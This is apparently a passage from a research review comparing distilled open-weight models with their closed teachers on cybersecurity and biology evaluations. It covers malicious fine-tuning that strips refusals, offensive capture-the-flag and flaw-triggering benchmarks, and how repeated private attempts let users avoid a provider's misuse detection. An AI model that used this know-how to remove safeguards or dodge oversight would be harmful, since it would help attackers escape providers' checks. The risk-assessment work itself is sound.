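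Longer attacks follow a similar pattern. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models on a simulated corporate network where a complete attack takes 32 steps. Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off, and required no particular skill from the operator. The best run completed 22 steps. Model quality still mattered a great deal. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o averaged 1.7 steps, while Claude Opus 4.6, released 18 months later, averaged 9.8.

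AISI also expresses ability as a time horizon, meaning how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the best models' estimated horizon on short cybersecurity tasks rose from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. If a developer reported only the lower figure for a closed teacher, a student tested with many more tokens could easily appear to have overtaken it.

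Raising the token limit helps less where a model gets little feedback. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, McFadyen and colleagues found that going from 16,000 to 10 million tokens added only 0.3 points. Laboratory biology differs from medical advice, but it also often lacks a quick and reliable check, so the cybersecurity results may not carry over to it.

### The teacher can have the same help

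Most of these student victories are open to the objection that the teacher could also try again. In the opening example, two attempts gave the student a 0.51 chance of success, against 0.5 for the teacher's single attempt, but two attempts would give the teacher 0.75. On any task where the teacher has the higher success rate per attempt, it stays ahead if both models get the same number of independent attempts and an equally good verifier. With equal attempts, the student can lead only by doing better on other tasks, including any that the teacher never solves.

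The formula for pass@k also gives the price of catching up. If the teacher succeeds with probability q, the student needs

attempts per teacher attempt = log(1 − q) / log(1 − p)

A student that succeeds 30% of the time needs about two attempts to have the same chance of at least one success as a single attempt by a teacher that succeeds 50% of the time. If each attempt costs less than half as much to run as the teacher's, the student would do better for the same money. On a hard task that the student solves 1% of the time and the teacher 10%, the student needs about ten and a half attempts. If the student's success rate is zero, it can't match the teacher with any number of attempts.

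However, giving two models the same help doesn't always preserve the gap between them. McFadyen and colleagues split a fixed budget into ten short attempts instead of using it all on one long attempt, and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. Newer models generally gained less from this than older ones on all five tests, partly because they had fewer failures left to correct. By contrast, newer models gained more than older ones from longer runs in the AISI studies. On the 32-step network attack, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving at a low level, while later models went on to complete more steps. Repeated short attempts may therefore bring a student closer to its teacher on short tasks, while large budgets may leave it further behind on long ones.

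But a malicious user may not be able to give the teacher the same help. A closed service can refuse requests, limit their number and close accounts, and every attempt gives it another chance to detect the misuse. If each hazardous attempt had an independent 5% chance of being detected, a user would have a 36% chance of making 20 attempts undetected and a 4% chance of making 64. A user of the student can run all 64 on private hardware, where no provider sees them. For that user, the student's score after many attempts may matter more than the teacher's, even if the teacher would score higher whenever both had the same help.

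How much this advantage matters depends on the target as well as the model. Wei and colleagues distinguish tasks that an attacker can restart from the same point, such as analysing a copy of a program, from attacks on live systems, which may lock an account or block the intruder after a few failures. Private attempts at restartable tasks carry almost no risk. On a live system, the defender can detect failed attempts whichever model made them, so the student's pass@1 is the more relevant score.

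## What happened when one developer tried all of these methods in biology and cybersecurity?

Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried further training, tools, imitation, voting and repeated attempts on it in biology and cybersecurity. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* compares the results with those of o3, then one of the company's strongest closed models. The further-trained versions came close to o3 but did not clearly outperform it in either domain.

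### The assumed attacker

OpenAI's researchers call their method malicious fine-tuning. They trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in a dangerous field, tested it and kept the resulting weights private. They wanted to estimate what a group with strong engineers, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars could do with the model after its release. Such a group could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch, but it could train an existing one much further. To simulate this group, the researchers used the same reinforcement learning software that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models.

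Computing costs alone would not stop this attacker from building a similar model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the main training run took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 processors. That would cost about $4 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The attacker's main limits must therefore be expertise, data and the cost of failed experiments.

The study did not cover richer organisations. METR (2025), an independent evaluation group that reviewed the method, gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and releases the new weights for others to build on.

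The researchers first made a version of gpt-oss that refused almost nothing and kept its general abilities. They then trained one specialist model for biology, with a web browser, and another for cybersecurity, with a computer terminal and a browser.

### Biology: close to o3, with much of the gain from browsing

The researchers compared the biology model with a helpful-only version of o3 on four internal tests. Three cover practical laboratory knowledge, and the fourth requires long written answers about biological threats.

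| Test | Expert score used for comparison | Trained gpt-oss against o3 | Trained gpt-oss against the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long written answers | 20% | below | above |
| Practical knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | one point above | below |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | below | below |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory protocols | 36.4% | below | below |

The one-point lead is fragile because the researchers measured it on a near-final version of gpt-oss. In the model card's results for the version OpenAI released, o3 had the highest score on the multiple-choice test too.

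Much of the improvement came from browsing and from the model no longer refusing to answer. Refusals had the clearest effect on the long written answers, where the ordinary gpt-oss scored zero because it refused. After training it exceeded the expert score, but the rise from zero is weak evidence of how much biology it had learned. On the protocol tests it still scored below the experts, even though the researchers had added training exercises aimed at that weakness.

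SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four further tests. On average, the trained model scored about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek-R1-0528 with browsing. SecureBio also set longer design problems and agent tasks, and probed the models by hand. According to OpenAI's summary, SecureBio found overall that the trained model was better than DeepSeek's but below o3 in reliability and depth. So the trained model could match o3 on short questions and still be worse at extended work.

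The comparison with other open models is less even because the researchers did not maliciously fine-tune DeepSeek-R1-0528, Kimi K2 or Qwen3 Thinking. They acknowledge that this underestimates what an attacker could get from those models. Even so, at least one of the three scored at or near the level of gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. This supported OpenAI's claim that the release would add little to what attackers already had, though the researchers warn that a series of small steps could still bring open models to a dangerous level.

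Majority voting did not raise the score on the multiple-choice test. Many of its questions require facts known only to people who have done the work or know others in the field, and voting can't supply those facts.

OpenAI had also filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's training text, and an attacker might try to put that knowledge back. The researchers tested indirectly whether this would work. They took o4-mini, a closed model with similar general scores but about twice as much biology-related text in its pretraining, and trained it not to refuse. It did no better than gpt-oss on the biology tests. Adding biology text might therefore not help an attacker quickly, but the researchers did not try it on gpt-oss itself, and they list that omission among the ways their study might have underestimated the model's potential.

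### Cybersecurity: little gain from any method

For cybersecurity, the researchers trained gpt-oss on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, mostly from secondary-school and university competitions, and held back the professional ones for the final test. A model passed a challenge if at least one of 12 attempts succeeded. They also tested whether models could carry out complete attacks on five simulated networks.

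No version of gpt-oss beat o3 on any of these tests. The trained model scored 3 percentage points below o3 on the professional challenges, according to the model card, and its gain over the original gpt-oss was small enough to be due to chance. Without hints, every model scored zero on the simulated networks. Those results show that both models were far from carrying out an attack unaided, but not which was closer.

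Removing refusals and browsing the web had helped most in biology, but they helped little in cybersecurity. The original gpt-oss never refused a task in these tests, so there were no refusals to remove. The trained model had a browser but did not try to use it in 74% of its attempts, and browsing found something useful in only 4%.

The researchers then tried imitation, which was the part of the study closest to distillation from a closed model. They had an internal precursor of o3 attempt some of the training challenges and trained gpt-oss on only the successful runs. This filtered distillation can in principle lift a student above its teacher's single-attempt score, but here it brought no improvement. Having gpt-oss first put the runs into its own words, which should have made them easier to learn from, didn't help either.

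One possible reason is that the runs were too easy. They came from secondary-school challenges and others with no assigned level, while the test used professional-level challenges. The untrained gpt-oss already did well at the secondary-school level, so many of the runs may have demonstrated things it could already do.

In another method, the model proposed several possible next actions at each step and chose the best, which produced only a small gain. None of the additional methods added more than four points, and none would have brought gpt-oss level with o3.

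These gains look small compared with those Wei and colleagues achieved with little compute on another open-weight agent. Their model was weaker and their challenges were easier, which left more room for improvement. OpenAI also gave credit in its main scores if any of 12 attempts succeeded, so those scores already included much of the benefit of retrying.

### The estimate of 367 attempts

The researchers also asked how many attempts gpt-oss would need to solve 75% of the professional challenges. They fitted this curve to its measured scores:

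pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance of success on one attempt, and α accounts for a model's tendency to repeat its own mistakes. Attempts are independent if α is 1, but if α is 0.5, a hundred attempts count as only ten independent ones. The fitted curve reached 75% at 367 attempts per challenge.

The researchers call this a naive estimate, and it could be far off. The curve treats the challenges as equally hard, and it must eventually reach 100%. But if gpt-oss had no chance on more than a quarter of the challenges, no number of attempts would get it to 75%. The researchers think a well-funded group could afford this many attempts when searching published code for flaws, but that having to make so many would deter an intruder trying to stay hidden on a live system.

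### Why the cybersecurity model failed

Most of the failures came from weaknesses in carrying out any long task on a computer and had little to do with security. The model wasted time on slow commands, made errors in using its tools and misunderstood their time limits. It also abandoned promising approaches too early, or guessed an answer instead of continuing. On the simulated networks, it made poor use of the hints. Because gpt-oss had already been trained extensively on long computer tasks, the researchers were not surprised that 264 more security exercises did little to fix these weaknesses.

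If they are right, a developer could make an open model more dangerous in cybersecurity just by making it a better general agent, without any security training. An assessor who looked only for security data in the model's training would miss the added danger.

Closed models improved quickly at about this time. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that scores on capture-the-flag challenges rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. OpenAI does not say how much of the increase came from better general agency, so it is consistent with the diagnosis but does not prove it.

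### What the outside reviewers could check

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review the method before release. METR made 17 recommendations and judged six highly urgent. METR counted eight that OpenAI carried out, including five of the urgent ones, while OpenAI counted nine. One recommendation led OpenAI to correct a protocol test that overestimated performance and rerun all the models on it.

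The review covered only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 working days. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI approval over the published text. METR says the approval process did not alter its conclusions, though OpenAI had METR remove one reference to an unpublished draft.

OpenAI's main conclusion was that even the maliciously trained gpt-oss did not reach "High" capability, its label for a model that could significantly increase existing routes to severe harm. METR had asked for clear criteria for that label, the one urgent recommendation that OpenAI only partly met. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it did not share them. Outsiders can therefore check that gpt-oss generally scored below o3, but not how far either model was from the "High" threshold that mattered for the release.

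OpenAI also rejected a suggestion to count a closed model's refusals as failures, which would have estimated how much an open model adds for someone the closed service turns away. OpenAI answered that its closed models rarely refuse these tests because most of the questions are harmless stand-ins for dangerous work. For the same reason, the tests provide little evidence about the advantage an open model has when a request is openly malicious.

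### How much does this say about students and teachers?

The study is only partly a test of distillation, because gpt-oss learned by copying o3 or its precursor only in the imitation experiment. The researchers used o3 to prepare some of the biology exercises, but they rewarded gpt-oss for solving them, not for reproducing o3's answers. The study mainly shows how capable one well-trained open model could become with extra training in 2025, compared with o3.

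OpenAI had already put gpt-oss through extensive reinforcement learning, so it had less to gain from more than many students would, and the researchers did not expect dramatic changes. Nvidia's 14-billion-parameter student, which slightly outperformed its teacher in programming, had learned only by imitation before its reinforcement learning started. An open model at that earlier stage might improve far more in cybersecurity than gpt-oss did.

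A determined attacker might also do better than the researchers. Their datasets were small and uneven, with many cryptography puzzles but no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. Their agents worked alone with basic tools, although other researchers have had better results from scaffolds that track progress and divide the work among several agents. The model card describes the cybersecurity scores as probable lower bounds, even though the study was meant to estimate the worst case.

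However, the comparison favoured gpt-oss in one respect, because it received special training in each field and o3 did not. Giving o3 the same training would probably have widened the gap, so gpt-oss's failure to overtake o3 is more telling than it would be in a matched comparison.

The measured order could still be due to chance. The researchers say that some of the confidence intervals are several points wide, especially in cybersecurity. The true uncertainty there is larger, because they calculated the intervals by resampling the attempts on each challenge, which captures variation between runs but not the choice of challenges. They also call them 95% intervals, but the 5th and 95th percentiles they describe using give 90% intervals. A 3-point gap on the professional challenges could easily disappear with a different set of challenges.

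### Has the pattern held since 2025?

o3 is no longer a useful stand-in for the closed frontier. It was below OpenAI's High level in both domains. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three GPT-5.6 models, including the cheapest, as High in both. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed Astra at the next level, Critical, in cybersecurity. OpenAI applies that label to Astra because, with the right tools and access, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A student of a model like that could remain well below its teacher and still be far more dangerous than o3.

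No known test from 2026 repeats the experiment by maliciously fine-tuning an open-weight language model and comparing it with a strong closed model. It is therefore unknown whether newer open models would also fall short of closed ones.

Meta based a similar release decision on a weaker test, described in its *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026). It assessed its 32-billion-parameter open-weight coding model in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Meta assumed an attacker with no expertise in developing language models, so it did not test malicious fine-tuning, and it compared the model only with other open models. Given ten attempts at each of 40 professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, Meta's model solved 10 and gpt-oss-120b solved 11. Meta says it intends to include malicious fine-tuning in later assessments.

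OpenAI recorded no refusals in its cybersecurity tests of gpt-oss, but Meta saw the model sometimes explain in general terms how to solve a challenge without attempting it, and suspected a mild form of refusal. The difference may come from the software around the model or from what each company counted as a refusal. Either way, an ordinary test could understate what the model can do.

The closest fine-tuning study from 2026, AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models*, tested whether removing hazardous data before training makes protein models safer. Filtering weakened the targeted abilities and left others largely intact, but the protection did not necessarily survive fine-tuning. This is a reason for caution about OpenAI's indirect evidence that an attacker would gain little by restoring filtered-out biology, though protein models may behave differently from language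 models.

Newer evidence also suggests that imitation can matter more in security than the 2025 experiment implied. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, summarises a later OpenAI experiment on coding and defensive security. After imitation and then a little reinforcement learning, students trained on a teacher's exact reasoning did better than students trained on summaries of it. O'Shei gives no scores for the teacher, so the article does not show whether any student came close to matching it.

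In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models made by further training gpt-oss, without a new worst-case study. It reasoned that its earlier 2025 study still applied because it had added no biology or cybersecurity data. That is reasonable if the earlier study found the most capability an attacker could get from gpt-oss, since an attacker could start from either model. But gpt-oss failed in cybersecurity mainly because of general weaknesses, so leaving out security data would not be enough to show that a descendant was safe if it had become a much better agent. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which developers would test every open-weight release after adversarial fine-tuning and count distillation among the changes others might make to it.

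## Have distilled open models overtaken their teachers in cybersecurity?

Open-weight student models have matched their teachers on several narrow cybersecurity tests, and some have surpassed them. The best evidence with a closed teacher is a 2026 study of software repair, in which the student's and teacher's scores were too close to tell which was better. Another student clearly outscored its teacher at triggering known software flaws, but that teacher was also open-weight and lacked some of the student's advantages. None of these studies shows a student overtaking one of the strongest closed models. Their results are still more favourable to distillation than OpenAI's work on gpt-oss, where imitating another model's successful runs brought no improvement.

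### Why running the software helps the student

In much of cybersecurity, a program can check an answer by running the software. CyberGym, a benchmark that several of these studies use, contains 1,507 real flaws from 188 open-source projects. An agent receives the source code and a short description of a flaw, and must produce an input that triggers it. The benchmark then runs that input on the versions of the software from before and after the developers fixed the flaw. The agent succeeds only if the input crashes the earlier version but not the later one.

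Data in *Mastermind* (Du, Luu and colleagues, 2026) show why the second version matters. The closed model GPT-5.5 had eight attempts at each of 200 CyberGym tasks. It solved 126, and on another 20 its best result was a crash of the wrong kind. A test that accepted any crash would have counted 146 tasks as solved.

A check this strict rarely accepts a wrong answer, so developers can rely on it for filtering, rewards and choosing among attempts. However, Du and colleagues found three tasks where even CyberGym's official solutions failed the check.

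Running the software also helps an agent while it works. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) covers 360 runs by open-weight models on ten CyberGym tasks. In almost every run, the model identified the faulty function and the missing safeguard. Models failed because they could not build the exact input needed or did not learn from a rejected one, and they recovered in the runs where they inspected their own output. These models seem to need better working habits more than a deeper understanding of software flaws, and a teacher's successful runs can demonstrate those habits.

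### CyberForge: level with a small closed teacher

In *CyberForge*, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) trained three sizes of Google's open-weight model Gemma 4 on runs by GPT-5.4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller closed models. They kept only runs that passed an execution check, so this is filtered distillation. The purpose is defensive, as the agent has to repair a flaw. Several of the researchers work at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

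They tested the students on SEC-bench, which has 150 flaws in C and C++ software, and on PatchEval, which has 230 flaws in three other languages. The training data contained none of those three languages. The table gives the percentage of flaws each model repaired.

| Student | SEC-bench before | SEC-bench after | Teacher | Gap recovered | PatchEval before | PatchEval after | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
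| Gemma 4 31B | 58.0 | 72.7 | 74.0 | 92% | 12.2 | 14.8 | 13.0 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 8.7 | 16.7 | 74.0 | 12% | 3.9 | 12.8 | 13.0 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 6.0 | 9.3 | 74.0 | 5% | 2.6 | 9.1 | 13.0 |

On SEC-bench, the largest student made 87 repairs before training and 109 after, while the teacher made 111. The teacher's lead of two tasks has a 95% interval from about −9 to 11 percentage points, so either model could be better. The student's improvement is much more certain. After training, it solved 30 tasks it had previously failed and failed 8 it had previously solved. If training had made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 2,000 tests.

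The same student scored above its teacher on PatchEval, solving about 34 tasks to the teacher's 30. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −5 to 8 points, which includes zero. Even in the best case for the student, where it solved every task the teacher did plus four more, two equally good models would produce such a result one time in eight.

The gap recovered on PatchEval is (14.8 − 12.2) / (13.0 − 12.2), or 325%. This figure is meaningless because the teacher originally led by only about two tasks.

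PatchEval also separates these models poorly. The 12-billion-parameter student almost matched the teacher there, but made fewer than a quarter as many repairs as the teacher on SEC-bench. On nearly nine in ten PatchEval tasks, every model in the table failed, so few tasks can show that one model is better than another.

A second, looser scoring rule credits any repair that blocks the known attack. Under this rule, the largest student scored 16.5% and the teacher 15.2%. Both scored higher than under the strict rule, so a repair can block the known attack and still fail a closer examination. A developer who trained a student with the looser rule would reward some of these incomplete repairs.

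### Which tasks did the student learn to solve?

Lbath and colleagues also broke down the largest student's 109 SEC-bench solutions. The student had already solved 79 of those tasks before training. The teacher could solve another 20, and neither the teacher nor the untrained student had solved the remaining ten.

Those ten tasks are the strongest sign that the student gained something its teacher lacked. They are weaker evidence than they appear, because a model that solves a task one time in three will usually fail it in a single run. Repeated runs of the teacher and the untrained student would show how many of the ten neither model can solve. The teacher also solved at least 12 tasks that the student failed.

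In one variant of the experiment, the researchers trained Gemma 4 31B on its own successful runs instead of a stronger teacher's, and its SEC-bench score rose from 58.0% to 64.7%. The student therefore outscored its teacher, which was the same model before this training, and the only new information it received was which runs had passed the check. The theory of filtering predicts this gain, but with 150 tasks it could be due to chance. The strict score on PatchEval barely changed, from 12.2% to 12.4%.

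The small students did badly on SEC-bench for different reasons. The smallest, E4B, solved 14 tasks after training. The teacher had solved all 14, and none was among the nine that E4B had solved before, so training replaced its few abilities instead of adding to them. The 12-billion-parameter model often edited code without testing the result. After training, it made and tested an edit on about 83% of tasks, up from about 21%, but its success rate on those tasks stayed flat. The largest model already tested its work on most tasks before training, and training raised its success rate on those tasks by about 10 points.

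Training on too little data made the 12-billion-parameter student worse. In separate experiments with Gemma 4 31B as the teacher, the student scored 3.6% after training on 220 runs, below its original 8.7%. With 880 runs it reached 16.0%, and the scores were still rising.

### Two students against one teacher

Lbath and colleagues report a much larger student lead when they combine two 31-billion-parameter students, one trained on GPT-5.4-mini's runs and the other on Gemma's own runs. Counting a task as solved if either student solved it, the pair solved 82.0% of SEC-bench, against 74.0% for the teacher. This is a real gain for someone who can run both students and test their repairs, but the comparison is uneven because the students had two attempts at each task and the teacher had only one. The researchers also used the benchmark's own check to choose which repair to keep.

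A second run would probably have raised the teacher's score too. To reach 82.0%, the teacher would have had to solve 12 of the 39 tasks it failed the first time. The study does not report a second run, and the teacher might well have fallen short, because two different models tend to have fewer failures in common than two runs of the same model.

The single-student comparison also favoured the student in some ways. The researchers adapted its training runs to SEC-bench's commands and file layout, so the student had practised the test's format. Step limits also differed between runs. The student's gain on PatchEval, which used a different test environment, was small but suggests that the student learned more than the format.

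Reaching parity was cheap. Creating the training tasks and collecting runs from both teachers cost $1,032, including $739 in OpenAI charges for GPT-5.4-mini. That excludes the final training, which required only one high-end graphics processor per student. But GPT-5.4-mini was well short of the frontier. In the tests by Du and colleagues, it solved 42.5% of the CyberGym tasks within eight attempts, compared with 63.0% for GPT-5.5.

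### OpenAegis: a clear lead over an open-weight teacher

*CyberFactory* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger lead on CyberGym. The student, OpenAegis, is a version of Qwen 3.5 (open-weight, 397 billion parameters) trained on successful runs by GLM 5.2 (open-weight, 744 billion parameters). The table also includes Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model that was not a teacher.

| Model | Conditions | CyberGym score |
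|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 (the student before training) | one hour per task | 29.6 |
| GLM 5.2 (the teacher) | one hour, no guidance | 43.3 |
| GLM 5.2 with written guidance | 15 minutes, average of five runs | 46.5 |
| Kimi K2.7 | one hour | 51.7 |
| OpenAegis without summaries of earlier work | one hour | 52.1 |
| OpenAegis with summaries | one hour | 58.1 |

The teacher began 13.7 points ahead, but the student gained 28.5 points and finished 14.8 points ahead. The student therefore recovered 208% of the original gap, which was large enough to make this ratio informative. On CyberGym's full set of tasks, each score would have a standard error of about 1.3 points, so chance cannot explain the student's lead.

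Guidance from the researchers explains part of this result. While collecting the training data, Yang and colleagues gave the teacher, GLM 5.2, a general written procedure for analysing flaws. GLM 5.2 used the recommended kind of exploration in about 4% of runs without the guidance and in nearly all runs with it. No model received the guidance in the main test, but OpenAegis had learned to follow it and used that kind of exploration 1.3 times per run on average. The student therefore benefited from expert advice that the teacher did not have during the test.

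The researchers did not run a matched comparison, which would give the teacher the same guidance as the student and a full hour. With guidance and only 15 minutes, GLM 5.2 scored 46.5%, higher than its score after an hour without guidance. Against that score, the student's lead shrinks to 11.6 points.

The scaffold's handling of long runs may explain some more of the lead. It summarised earlier work when a run grew too long, and without this feature OpenAegis scored 52.1%. According to Yang and colleagues, every model used the same scaffold, so the teacher should have had summaries too, but only the student had trained on runs that contained them. The smallest lead that the published figures allow is 52.1% for the student without summaries to 46.5% for the teacher with guidance. Giving the teacher an hour with guidance could plausibly have closed that gap.

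The one-hour limit may also have favoured the student. OpenAegis uses 17 billion parameters per token and GLM 5.2 uses 40 billion, so on similar hardware the student could take more steps in the same time. That would be an advantage for a user, but not evidence of greater skill.

The most serious doubt is whether OpenAegis was trained on some of the test tasks. Yang and colleagues drew part of their training data from ARVO and OSS-Fuzz, two public sources of software flaws. CyberGym's tasks come from the same two sources, according to Du and colleagues. *CyberFactory* reports no check for tasks that appear in both sets. If many do, OpenAegis might partly be recalling solutions, and its score would overstate how well it handles new flaws. Testing it on flaws published after the training data was collected would settle the question.

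The teacher's score depends heavily on its scaffold. *DoGNAVY-Exploit* (2026) gave GLM 5.2 a more elaborate scaffold, in which several agents work in parallel with expert knowledge and a shared memory. This system solved 97.5% of Cybench, a set of 40 professional capture-the-flag challenges, on the first attempt. Cybench and CyberGym are different tests, but every part of the scaffold improved the system's performance, so GLM 5.2's score with a plain scaffold probably understates what it can do.

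### Mastermind: a student that only plans

Mastermind resembles the missing case, a student of closed models that then went through reinforcement learning. Du and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model with 35 billion parameters, on runs recorded in Claude Code and Codex, the coding tools of Anthropic and OpenAI. They then trained it with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, on 260 CyberGym tasks and tested it on 200 others.

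The study cannot show whether this student overtook its teachers, because the student only writes plans for another model to carry out and has no score of its own. *Mastermind* gives scores for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 mini but does not say which models produced the recorded runs. Claude Code can run other companies' models, and the researchers used it to run GLM 5.1, so some of the teachers may not have been closed. No Claude model has a score in the results, and in one trial run Claude Opus 4.8 refused the task before doing any useful work.

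The results show how much a model's score can change with the help it receives. Each model in the table had up to eight 15-minute attempts at each task.

| Model that carried out the work | Eight separate attempts | Attempts informed by earlier failures | With the untrained planner | With the trained planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini (closed) | 42.5 | 53.0 | 45.0 | 60.0 |
| GLM 5.1 (open-weight) | 54.5 | 67.0 | 58.5 | 71.0 |
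| GPT-5.5 (closed) | 63.0 | 77.0 | 72.5 | 84.5 |

Training the planner added 12 to 15 points in every row, although the researchers trained it only with GPT-5.4 mini. The trained planner's advantage over learning from earlier failures is smaller. For GPT-5.5 it is 7.5 points, with a 95% interval from about 0 to 15.

With the trained planner, GLM 5.1 scored 71.0%, so a system made entirely of open-weight models beat the 63.0% that GPT-5.5 scored from eight separate attempts without the planner. But GPT-5.5 scored 84.5% with the same planner.

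GPT-5.5 solved 23.5% of the tasks in a single 15-minute attempt, compared with OpenAegis's 58.1%. This gap does not show that a distilled open model has overtaken a strong closed one, because OpenAegis had four times as long per task, used a different scaffold, and may have trained on some of the test. GPT-5.5's first attempt succeeded 47.0% of the time when the trained planner gave it a plan, so much of its apparent weakness came from choosing a poor approach.

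### Other students and their teachers

Earlier students had also matched open-weight teachers. Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 486 runs from two open-weight teachers, DeepSeek-V3-0324 and Qwen3-Coder. All the runs had passed an execution check. On 323 capture-the-flag tasks, the student scored 31.9% and DeepSeek-V3-0324 scored 30.3%, a difference of about five tasks. For some of the training tasks, the teachers had hints from human contestants' published solutions. These hints raised the teachers' success rate by up to 64%, so the student also learned indirectly from people.

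Execution checks may not be essential to such results. In *Cyber-Zero*, by Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), DeepSeek-V3-0324 generated both the agent's actions and the computer's responses, without running any real software. A student of the same size, trained on these simulated runs, scored 33.4% on the same 323 tasks, slightly more than the student trained on checked runs. However, it was trained on 9,464 runs, about twenty times as many. Execution checks may therefore reduce the amount of data a student needs, although the two studies differ in other ways. The student still scored below Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 37.2%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 43.3%, neither of which was its teacher.

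*Cyber-Zero* also complicates the gpt-oss study's suggestion that a better general agent will be better at cybersecurity. An open model that other researchers had trained for software engineering scored 12.7% on these tasks, while a general Qwen2.5 model of the same size scored 23.2%. A smaller version of the specialised model scored zero because it no longer followed instructions properly. Narrow training in a neighbouring skill can evidently make a model worse at cybersecurity, even if broad improvement as an agent helps.

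Students have gained a wider lead on tests of security knowledge. In *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models*, Levi, Ohayon and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b to write training answers for four smaller models. On nine question-answering tests, the three students with 8 to 20 billion parameters averaged between 80% and 82%, compared with 74.2% for the teacher. The student with 4 billion parameters averaged only 72.7%.

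The student with 14 billion parameters led its teacher by 12.6 points on the four tests that the researchers credit to their own earlier work, but by only 3.5 points on the other five. The teacher scored higher on one of those five, CyberMetric. The researchers ran gpt-oss-120b at medium reasoning effort, which may have lowered its scores.

The students' extra knowledge probably came from outside the teacher. Experts had specified how to structure each type of answer, and gpt-oss-120b wrote the answers using retrieved documents. When Levi and colleagues had a different model write the answers for the smallest student, the student's average only fell from 72.7% to 72.3%. A student can therefore exceed its teacher in factual knowledge if the teacher mainly rewrites better sources. The closed teacher's test results would be a poor guide to how such a student performs.

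*CT0* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) describes another recent student, a model with about 4 billion parameters from the security company Alias Robotics, but its results do not allow a comparison with the teacher. The paper does not name the teacher, a larger open model, and none of the reported scores can be identified as the teacher's. On-policy distillation raised the student from 13 to 36 correct answers on the 171 smaller steps that make up Cybench's challenges. The test allows one attempt and five actions per step. Under those limits, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 29.2% and Mistral Large 4 scored 54.4%, so the results are a doubtful guide to what the strongest models can do.

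### What the benchmarks leave out

These tests cover only part of what an attacker has to do. In CyberGym, the agent starts with a description of the flaw. Checking the agent's work also relies on a repaired version of the software, which does not exist for a flaw that nobody has reported. Someone searching for unknown flaws can still see whether a program crashes, but will find it harder to tell an important flaw from a harmless error.

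Triggering a flaw is also much easier than using it to take control of a system. A separate benchmark, ExploitGym, tests the harder task. *DoGNAVY-Exploit* reports that its scaffold solved 157 ExploitGym tasks with GLM 5.3, but neither *CyberForge* nor *CyberFactory* gives an ExploitGym score for a student or a teacher.

Nobody defends the systems in these benchmarks. An agent can crash a program hundreds of times without alerting anyone, and it never has to move through a network, keep its access or hide what it has done. None of these studies tested a student and its teacher on anything like AISI's 32-step network attack.

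OpenAegis, the strongest of these students, does worse on longer tasks. It solved 58.1% of CyberGym tasks overall but 48.7% of those that took more than 40 tool calls. Yang and colleagues don't report the teacher's score on these longer tasks, so the student's lead might be larger or smaller there.

The tie on SEC-bench is also weak evidence about whole operations, because small differences in reliability compound with each step. The results are consistent with the student actually being 11 points worse than its teacher on each task.

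## Have distilled open models overtaken their teachers in biology and chemistry?

At least one open-weight student has outscored its reported closed teacher on biology research questions with known answers. Another, trained only to imitate its closed teacher, nearly matched it. There are fewer results in chemistry, and in those the student performed worse than its teacher. None of these studies tested whether a student or its teacher could help anyone succeed in a laboratory.

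### Why a laboratory is a poor verifier

The quickest way to check many answers in biology and chemistry is an experiment that takes weeks. If the experiment fails, the result alone may not show whether the plan was bad or was carried out badly.

Such delays rule out ordinary reinforcement learning on laboratory results. One of the mathematics experiments described earlier used more than a million attempts by a small model. A laboratory that tested answers in weekly batches of 100 would need about 190 years to check a million.

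Much laboratory skill is tacit, meaning that people learn it through practice and rarely write it down. An experienced scientist may sense that an experiment is going wrong before any measurement confirms it. A teacher model trained mostly on text may lack this skill, in which case it cannot pass it on.

A single wrong detail can also ruin an otherwise good answer. *Cell-o1* (2025) tested models on matching each cell in a batch with its type. GPT-4o-mini labelled 26% of the cells correctly but got fewer than 0.3% of the batches entirely right. *GeneBench-Pro*, a test of long analyses of biological data, found a similar weakness in much stronger models. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 16.0% of the problems and GPT-5.5 solved 12.0%. The models often completed large parts of the work and identified warning signs in the data, but failed to change their analysis in response. An untrained reader might find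 most of such an answer convincing.

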